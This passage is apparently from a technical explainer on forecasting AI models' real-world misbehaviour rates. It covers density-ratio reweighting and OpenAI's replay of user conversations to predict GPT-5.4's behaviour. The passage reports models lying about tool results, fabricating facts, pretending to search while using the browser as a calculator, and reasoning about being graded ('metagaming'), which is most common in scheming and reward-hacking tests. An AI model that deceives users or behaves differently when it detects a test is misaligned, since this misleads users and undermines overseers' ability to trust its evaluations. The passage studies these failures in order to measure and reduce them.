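| r_a with a = 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.026% | 0.006 |
| w truncated at 2 | 2 | 0.030% | 0.007 |
| Square root of w | 2.24 | 0.032% | 0.008 |
| r_a with a = 0.1 | 3.57 | 0.045% | 0.012 |
| w | 5 | 0.060% | 0.016 |

All the bounded weights give estimates that are more stable but too low. The added stability can outweigh the bias when data are scarce: below about 20,000 tests, r_a with a = 0.5 has a smaller mean squared error than w. However, at that sample size the standard error of plain reweighting is already about 60% of R_Q, so neither estimate is very accurate. An evaluator who wants to avoid understating the risk should probably prefer the noisier estimate from w, because its standard error gives some indication of the uncertainty.

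Because m is at most 1, truncation biases the estimate downward by at most 1 − E_P[min(w, D)]. This limit depends only on the weights, so calculating it requires no graded outputs. Adding it to the truncated estimate gives a valid upper bound on R_Q. With D = 2 in the example, the limit is 3 percentage points, which makes the upper bound about 50 times the true risk. The limit is this loose because it is calculated as if every output whose weight was cut were harmful.

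### Weighting a mixture of test and deployment data

The relative ratio is the correct weight when the graded outputs come from the mixture itself. Suppose each of n graded outputs comes from deployment with probability a and from evaluation otherwise. Under covariate shift, the average of r_a(x) y over these outputs has an expected value of exactly R_Q. Its variance is at most

E_mix[r_a² y]/n = E_Q[r_a y]/n ≤ R_Q/(a n),

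where E_mix is an average over the mixture. This is the earlier variance bound with B = 1/a, and it holds however different P and Q are.

A mixture lets an evaluator use fewer deployment outputs by adding more evaluation outputs. In the request example, reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 168,000 outputs from deployment alone or 730,000 from evaluation alone. With a = 0.5, it takes about 262,000 outputs, half of them from deployment. With a = 0.1, it takes about 530,000, but only 53,000 of them come from deployment.

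Other sampling schemes can do better. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) explains that the estimate has the lowest variance when samples that contribute a lot to it are drawn more often. For a harm label, this means choosing each kind of input in proportion to q(x)√m(x), which would make about 34% of the test requests sensitive. That is close to the test in the previous section that needed only 59,000 samples. But the evaluator would have to know the conditional risk m(x) in advance, while a mixture requires only deployment data.

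The mixture also reduces the error from conditional shift. If m_P and m_Q differ, the estimate falls short of R_Q by

(1 − a) E_P[r_a(m_Q − m_P)].

Suppose again that sensitive requests are ten times as dangerous in deployment as in the test, so that R_Q is 0.51%. Reweighted test results still give 0.06%, while an equal mixture gives 0.43%. Five of every six sensitive requests in the mixture come from deployment, and their outputs reflect the higher risk.

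This advantage depends on having outputs from real use. Running an earlier model's traffic through the new model before release would capture hidden features, but not changes in tools or in how people use the new model. After release, the evaluator could also average only the graded deployment outputs. That estimate has a larger variance than the mixture estimate but doesn't assume covariate shift.

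### Estimating the relative ratio by least squares

Yamada and colleagues estimate r_a with relative unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (RuLSIF), which needs only ungraded inputs from P and Q.

1. Model the ratio as g(x), the sum of θ_l K(x, x_l) over the deployment inputs x_l. The kernel K(x, x_l) = exp(−‖x − x_l‖²/(2σ²)) measures how close x is to x_l, and the coefficients θ_l are unknown.

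2. Write down the squared error of g over the mixture, ½ E_mix[(g − r_a)²]. Expanding it produces a term containing r_a times the mixture density, which is just q. The error therefore equals

   J = (a/2) E_Q[g²] + ((1 − a)/2) E_P[g²] − E_Q[g] + a constant,

   and the unknown ratio no longer appears except in the constant.

3. Replace the averages over P and Q with sample averages, and add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients to discourage overfitting.

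4. Solve for the coefficients: θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h. The vector h contains the average of each kernel over the deployment inputs. The matrix H contains the averages of products of two kernels, with weight a on deployment inputs and 1 − a on evaluation inputs. I is the identity matrix.

5. Choose σ and λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the coefficients on part of the data and computing J on the rest.

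In the request example, we can replace the kernels with one indicator for each type of request. Without a penalty, the coefficient for sensitive requests is then their share of deployment divided by their share of the mixture. With a = 0.5, that is 5%/3%, or 1.67, which is the correct relative density ratio. A penalty of λ = 0.01 lowers this coefficient to 5%/(3% + 1%) = 1.25, but lowers the one for ordinary requests only from 0.98 to 0.97. Converted back into a density ratio, 1.25 becomes 1.67 instead of 5. The penalty affects rare types most, and these are often the ones that matter for harm.

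The fitted function can also be negative or exceed 1/a, even though the true ratio cannot. Kumagai and colleagues set negative coefficients to zero to avoid negative values. Their method is for cases with only a few inputs from each distribution. It learns from related datasets how to represent the inputs, then solves the same least-squares problem for the new pair of distributions.

#### Why a smaller maximum helps

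The main theoretical argument for r_a is about how quickly estimates improve with more data. Yamada and colleagues analyse estimates of the relative Pearson divergence, which is half the chi-squared divergence of Q from the mixture. The leading part of the error is proportional to the maximum of r_a divided by √n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. It also grows with the spread of r_a under P and Q.

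If the maximum of w is B, the maximum of r_a is B/(aB + 1 − a). For B = 100 and a = 0.5, that is 1.98. With n inputs from each distribution, the paper's upper bound on the variance of the divergence estimate then falls from about 25 million/n to about 6/n.

This comparison makes the relative ratio look somewhat better than it is, because the quantity being estimated also changes. In the request example, the chi-squared divergence falls from 0.16 to about 0.014 when the mixture replaces P. Yamada and colleagues found that too much smoothing can weaken tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Setting a to 0.95 sometimes made the ratio so flat that real differences were hard to detect. They also point out that their result on resistance to overfitting applies to the divergence, not to the ratio that reweighting requires.

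### Experiments on covariate shift

Yamada and colleagues tested relative weights by training models on one distribution and measuring their accuracy on another. In a simulation, they fitted a curve to 100 labelled points from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25, then tested it on a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.1. The maximum density ratio is about 44. Relative weights tended to produce smaller errors than flattened weights, and the errors varied much less between runs. Flattened weights are computed from an estimate of w, so errors in that estimate affect them, while RuLSIF estimates r_a directly.

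A second experiment used motion data from an iPod touch to recognise what its user was doing. The labelled data came from 20 existing users, and the classifier had to work for a new user who had provided only unlabelled data. The researchers trained on 500 labelled samples and 200 unlabelled ones, measured accuracy on another 800 samples from the new user, and repeated this 100 times. Mean accuracy was as follows.

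| Task | No weights | r_a with a = 0.5 | Square root of w | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |

Relative weights had the highest mean accuracy on all three tasks, although some margins were small. Plain weights did worse than no weights on two of the tasks. In the cycling task, the researchers attribute this to unstable estimates of w.

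These results are good evidence for using relative weights to train a classifier, but little evidence for using them to estimate a harm rate. A classifier trained with slightly wrong weights can still separate walking from cycling correctly, but any error in the weight on a harmful output directly changes the estimated harm rate.

Choosing a is also harder than it appears from these experiments. When Yamada and colleagues used the ratio to find outliers, small values of a tended to work best with few features and large values with many. On one set of newsgroup posts with 100 features, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method ranks outliers above ordinary items, rose from 0.672 at a = 0 to 0.823 at a = 0.95. Descriptions of AI inputs often have at least that many features. But in the request example, applying r_a with a = 0.95 to the test results barely changes the estimate,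 from 0.0199% with no correction to 0.0203%.

### Estimating a ratio that has no upper limit

An evaluator with only test results needs w itself, even if w has no maximum. Recent work shows that such a w can be used under assumptions about how often it is very large.

In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) fit a neural network directly to w, using the RuLSIF criterion with a = 0. They cap the network's output at a threshold that grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Their main result requires w to be locally smooth and to grow no faster than a polynomial in x. It also requires both w and the inputs to have sub-exponential tails under P, so the probability of a value above t falls at least exponentially in t.

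This excludes the simple case of two normal distributions with equal variances and different means, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. With d features, smoothness β and n inputs, the mean squared error falls as n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features and β = 2, halving the error would take about 67 million times as many inputs.

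Their simulations show how much even a few features can increase the error. Each feature followed a gamma distribution with a slightly larger shape parameter in deployment. With one feature, the network's mean squared error on evaluation inputs was 0.099 when it was trained on 200 inputs from each distribution and 0.013 when it was trained on 3,000. With five features, the errors were 4.03 and 1.35. The variance of w is 5 with five features, so guessing 1 for every input would give an error of 5, only a little higher than the network's error after training on 200 inputs. On deployment inputs, where the ratios are larger, the error after training on 3,000 inputs was still 37.

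Xu and colleagues also found that weighting can make a regression model worse. With 3,000 labelled evaluation samples and little noise, an unweighted model had a mean squared error of 0.119 on deployment inputs. Weighting by the true ratio raised the error to 0.193, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 0.332. Under covariate shift, the function to learn is the same in evaluation and deployment, so an unweighted model can learn it well enough for both. This result suggests that an evaluator can fit the conditional-risk model m̂ from the previous section without weights. However, an unweighted harm rate still estimates R_P, not R_Q.

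#### Converting the relative ratio back

In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the relative ratio as an intermediate step in estimating w. They estimate r_a with a kernel method, set negative values to zero, and cap the result at D/(aD + 1 − a), the value of r_a when w = D. They then convert the result back to w, which gives an estimate between 0 and D.

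They allow w to have heavier tails than Xu and colleagues do. The average of w^k under P must be finite for some k above 2, and it is finite for every k when two normal distributions differ only in their means. The inputs must lie in a compact region, and the relative ratio must have smoothness s of at least 1/2 on a scale defined by the kernel.

If the threshold D grows at the right rate, the root-mean-square error in w has an upper bound proportional to

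n^(−(s/(2s + 1))(1 − 4/k)).

The theorem covers any k above 2, but this bound shrinks as the number of inputs grows only if k is above 4. With s = 1/2 and k = 8, halving the bound takes 256 times as many inputs. Even if every moment is finite, halving it takes about 16 times as many.

The constants can also be enormous. For two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, the average of w⁸ is about 1.4 trillion, and the error bound includes its square root. The prescribed threshold, on the other hand, can be too small. With s = 1/2 and k = 8, it is n^(1/16), which is only about 2.4 for a million inputs. This would cut the ratio for sensitive requests from 5 to 2.4. An evaluator can't use the theorem to choose a threshold for a real test.

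Converting r_a back to w also magnifies errors where w is large. With a = 0.5, an error of 0.001 in r_a changes w by about 0.02 when w is 5, but by about 5 when w is 99. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty, the truncation and the conversion all add bias. They leave a method for removing this bias to future work.

They argue that large samples are realistic because ungraded data are easy to collect. Their regression method learns at a nearly optimal rate across the whole range of smoothness they consider only if the number of ungraded inputs grows at least as fast as the number of labelled inputs raised to the power 1 + 1/(2s). At s = 1/2 this power is 2, so 10,000 labelled inputs would require about 100 million ungraded ones.

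The ratio must be even more precise when harms are rare. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias in the reweighted harm rate is at most the root-mean-square error in w times √R_P. To guarantee a bias below 10% of R_Q in the request example, that error must be below about 0.004. If the error were exactly n^(−1/4), this would take about three billion inputs from each distribution.

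## Forecasting GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from earlier conversations

An evaluator can avoid estimating a density ratio by testing the new model on inputs from real use. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as a forecast. They mainly tested this on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a March 2026 model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6 Astra, so the misbehaviour rates are out of date. The comparison of forecasts with outcomes is still useful, because it separates the error due to covariate shift from the error due to conditional shift.

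### How the study replayed conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a "prefix", and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment that imitates production.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
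4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and measure its rate. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

P is the distribution of simulated conversations, Q is GPT-5.4's real traffic, and x is the whole prefix. The forecast is R_P without reweighting, which sets the density ratio to 1 for every prefix. This assumes that people would bring the same conversations to GPT-5.4 as they had brought to its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

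The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex. The results therefore don't cover, for example, an attacker using the API.

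The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, and for these nine categories it also read the model's chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought may work less well for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning monitors have more trouble detecting misbehaviour from its reasoning.

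The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had handled them badly.

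The comparison covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the nine disallowed-content categories for which both methods give a prediction. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

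The gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on the extremism category. Every model scored 0% unsafe there on Challenging Prompts, so that method predicted no change in any of the three releases, and the study counts each tie as an error. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both close to guessing. The results favour the simulation, but with so few cases the size of its advantage is uncertain.

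### Predicting the rates

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. Some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a forecast that only distinguished common categories from rare ones would produce a high correlation.

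The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. Challenging Prompts gives no estimate for the last four categories.

| Category | Simulation | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
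| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | – | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | – | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | – | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the simulation predicted it to within 5%. But its forecasts for disallowed content were too low in 8 of the 11 categories, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in a safety forecast.

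#### No clear advantage over the previous model's rates

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The results did not support this hypothesis.

They scored each forecast by its average negative log-likelihood. If K of N real replies are bad and the forecast rate is p, the score is

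−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))/N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its mean score over all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

This measure depends mostly on common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation lost most heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and gained most on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, the simulation has the better mean score. Twenty categories are too few to show that the two forecasts are equally good, but the study gives no reason to think the simulation is better overall.

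Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer to GPT-5.4's rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate has barely moved. This is plausible, but splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because GPT-5.2's rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every large-change category. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

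#### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, although OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March. Either way, the two-week measurement period had not started. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but after the release.

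After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been, and the team had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table uses the counts and p-values that Williams and colleagues report for each stage.

| Stage | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
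|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to choose the signs of the differences between the two methods. The corrected p-value of 0.047 means that 24 of these give a mean difference at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one.

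Correcting a single mistyped number and a software bug changed how strong the evidence looked. Both corrections made the simulation's results worse, so the team is unlikely to have made them to favour it. The mistyped number accounts for the whole change in the mean score against GPT-5.2's rates. The team also advises against treating the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts as confirmation of its hypothesis, even though p is below 0.05.

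#### The forecasts published at release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included an early version of the forecasts for disallowed content. OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower, because the simulation measured the model without the other safeguards in ChatGPT. But the production rates in the later study were higher than forecast in 10 of the 11 categories. For sexual content, the forecast was about 47 per 100,000 and the production rate was 110.

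Part of this gap may come from changes in measurement. The system card puts GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content at about 60 per 100,000, while the study puts it at 89. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that leaving out a layer of safeguards makes a forecast cautious.

### Why prompts chosen for past failures are hard to convert into rates

OpenAI warns in the system card that error rates on Challenging Prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy on 21% of the challenging harassment prompts, about 330 times the rate of 0.063% for its replies in production.

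To turn the test scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category,

log q = α log x + β,

where x here is the share of unsafe answers on Challenging Prompts and q is the rate in production. They had results for only three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so they fitted two parameters to three points.

The line's prediction can be badly wrong when the new model's score lies outside the range of the earlier models' scores. For non-violent wrongdoing, the three earlier models gave unsafe answers to 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the prompts. GPT-5.4 gave none, so the line predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000, close to GPT-5.2's.

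Reweighting by category would not fix this, because the harassment prompts in the test are still the ones that earlier models failed on, which makes them much more likely than other harassment prompts to have whatever hidden features cause failures.

A set of prompts built from old failures also has fewer prompts on which a new model would fail for new reasons. GPT-5.4 could have stopped failing on the old non-violent prompts while failing about as often as before on others, which would fit the results. The old prompts are still useful for checking whether a new model still has known problems, and for testing for serious failures too rare to appear in a random sample.

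### Separating covariate shift from conditional shift

After release, the researchers could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4 → 5.4) its simulated rate on prefixes from its own traffic, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

r(5.4) − r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) − r(5.4 → 5.2)] + [r(5.4) − r(5.4 → 5.4)].

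This is the identity from the first section. The two terms in r(5.4 → 5.4) − r(5.4 → 5.2) use the same model and simulated environment and differ only in their prefixes, so their difference is the effect of covariate shift. The two terms in r(5.4) − r(5.4 → 5.4) have the same mix of prefixes and differ only in the environment, so their difference is the effect of conditional shift.

The average E_Q[m_P], which reweighting estimates indirectly, is the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4's real prefixes are run through the test environment, so no density ratio is needed. Using these prefixes avoids the problems of large weights and missing overlap, but it is only possible once people have used the new model.

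Williams and colleagues measure each part of the error as a ratio. The full error is the product of the two ratios, which can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

#### The error for calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

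Almost all of this error came from the environment. No category's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5 when the researchers replaced GPT-5.2's prefixes with GPT-5.4's. So even with the right mix of conversations, the simulated rate of calculator hacking would have been at most about 4.3 per 100,000. The environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8.

Reweighting the GPT-5.2 prefixes could not have corrected this. Even replaying GPT-5.4's own prefixes gave an estimate that was far too low, and reweighting could at best have matched that estimate.

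The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. They also conclude that with a perfect environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That figure depends on the assumption that changing the prefixes would have had the same effect in a perfect environment. The effect was measured in the flawed environment, where calculator hacking hardly ever happened. In a perfect environment the behaviour would have been more common, and the effect might have been larger or smaller. The size of each part also depends on which change comes first, as in the worked example with sensitive requests. It is reasonable to conclude that the environment caused the largest errors, but 2.5 is not a reliable limit for future forecasts.

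#### Improvements in later models

Some of the remaining covariate shift may come from using old conversations. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

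In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the simulation as experimental. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic had shown that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories and consistent with noise. This is good evidence that the conditional shift from the environment can be reduced, but it covers only disallowed content, which doesn't include calculator hacking.

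The improvement changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates. A developer who wants a track record of forecasts has to keep the old simulation running long enough to check its forecasts.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with real traffic. If the simulated environment lowers both models' misbehaviour rates by the same factor, the ratio between the rates is unaffected. An evaluator could then estimate the new model's real rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by that ratio.

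The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a corrected forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But across the nine disallowed-content categories that the study compares with Challenging Prompts, the correction helps in four and hurts in four, and the geometric mean error falls only from about 1.48 to 1.39. The environment evidently doesn't affect each model in the same way.

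### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast for a fixed list of categories doesn't cover problems that nobody has thought of, so the researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there are no more than ten new kinds, the total risk of missing any of them is below 5%.

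The audit found none, which fits the prediction. But the calculation assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit picked out calculator hacking when the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model with which that behaviour first appeared. This was an easy test, because calculator hacking was GPT-5.1's most common misbehaviour.

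Errors in the environment can also hide new behaviour from the audit. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, its simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would have been below the threshold, even though its real rate was 12 times the threshold. Even without such errors, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A later section covers estimators for such risks.

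### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent's live files and services can't simply be replayed, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent the response to each of GPT-5.5's tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex.

The simulated tool responses were easy to spot at first. When the researchers asked another instance of GPT-5.4 to judge which of two endings to the same session was real, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

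This is encouraging, but the researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds using the same kind of judge. They also improved the judge's instructions, but a different judge might still detect differences that this one missed. Comparing simulated misbehaviour rates with real ones is a better check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the simulated rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The researchers did not compare their forecasts for GPT-5.5's coding sessions with what GPT-5.5 later did.

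### How often models recognise tests

Replaying real conversations should also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the GPT-5.2 classifier described in the first section on GPT-5.2's simulated conversations too, and used a monitor to look for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model. Williams and colleagues give these rates:

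| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

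The amount of metagaming varies greatly between the traditional tests. GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight in mathematics problems, where it has little reason to, but did so in most of the tests for scheming and reward hacking, which measure misaligned behaviour. In the scheming tests, it also reasoned explicitly about being in an evaluation 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A model's awareness of being tested is therefore most likely to distort the results that matter most for safety. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

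The researchers also used monitors to judge whether this reasoning affected the model's decisions, and found that it did more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. These are one model's judgments of another's written reasoning, so they can't establish that the model would have behaved differently without that reasoning.

Simulated deployment looks almost identical to real use in these results, which supports the advice in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* to make test environments resemble deployment. However, the comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier replies come from an older one, and the new model might notice that it did not write them. The classifier also had to separate tests from real use in general. It might do better if asked specifically to separate real conversations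 from replayed ones, as with the coding sessions.

### Using public conversations instead of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues also tried it on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be published.

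The researchers replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to choose between two models on one category.

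In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models to the analysis, so their figures differ from the paper's. The table compares mean errors for misalignment categories with and without access to the model's chain of thought, which outside evaluators usually can't see.

| Analysis | Models | Error with chain of thought | Error without it |
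|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 | 3.6 times | 4.0 times |

In both analyses, the choice of models matters more on average than access to the chain of thought. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled when the grader could not see the reasoning.

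They also report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to check whether a developer has met a target such as halving the rate.

#### Much larger errors for agentic behaviour

Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents than in the other categories. These six include lying about tools and claiming to work in the background.

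A few very large errors probably account for much of the figure of 37. The six categories make up most of the post's eight misalignment categories, whose mean error was only 3.6 times, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. But a second measure, which allows for the noise in rare events, also showed significantly larger errors in these six categories.

The result is not surprising, because few WildChat conversations resemble agentic use. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agentic use is much less common than in Codex, so WildChat would probably be even worse for predicting the rates of coding agents.

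Calculator hacking is an exception. GPT-5.1 did it at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, even though the older models in the WildChat conversations could not have done it. So prefixes from older models' conversations can trigger a new model's misbehaviour, as long as the environment gives the new model the tools.

#### Comparing models from different companies

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

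The rankings may agree because the tendencies that cause ordinary failures also cause serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures too. The agreement would then reveal little about serious harm. Under either explanation, the agreement is only about the order of the models, and two sets of tests can rank models identically while both give the wrong harm rate. Nobody compared these results with the other companies' private traffic.

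### What reweighting WildChat could repair

An outside evaluator could try to correct WildChat by reweighting its conversations to match current use. Suppose conversations with at most two user messages make up 67% of WildChat but 40% of real traffic. If 10 in 100,000 short conversations lead to harm, and 40 in 100,000 longer ones do, the raw WildChat rate is about 20 per 100,000. Long conversations have a density ratio of 0.60/0.33, or about 1.8, and reweighting gives the correct rate of 28 per 100,000.

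The evaluator wouldn't need to see private conversations for this. The developer could publish the shares of traffic by length, language, topic and tool use, and anyone could calculate the weights from them. With only 100,000 conversations, though, a single harmful reply is a rate of 1 per 100,000, and uneven weights would make the estimates for rare categories even noisier.

Now suppose that long conversations in current use often involve tools that WildChat's users did not have, and lead to harm 80 times in 100,000 instead of 40. The true rate is then 52 per 100,000, but the reweighted estimate is still 28. Adding tool use to the description would reveal the problem but not solve it, because there is no overlap when WildChat has no conversations of that kind to give more weight to.

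People who agreed to publish their chats may also have avoided sensitive subjects or written about them more carefully, which a topic label would not capture.

Reweighting would also not fix errors caused by the simulated environment, because WildChat conversations are replayed in an imitation of production too. Recent private conversations already have nearly the right mix, but their mean error was still a factor of 1.75. Even perfect weights would therefore be unlikely to bring WildChat's error much below that level. Reducing it further would require improving the environment or grading real replies after release.

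## When an adversary selects the inputs

Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI replayed were presumably not trying to make the model misbehave. An adversary will look for the requests most likely to make it misbehave, which can raise the harm rate without changing anything the evaluator records about each request.

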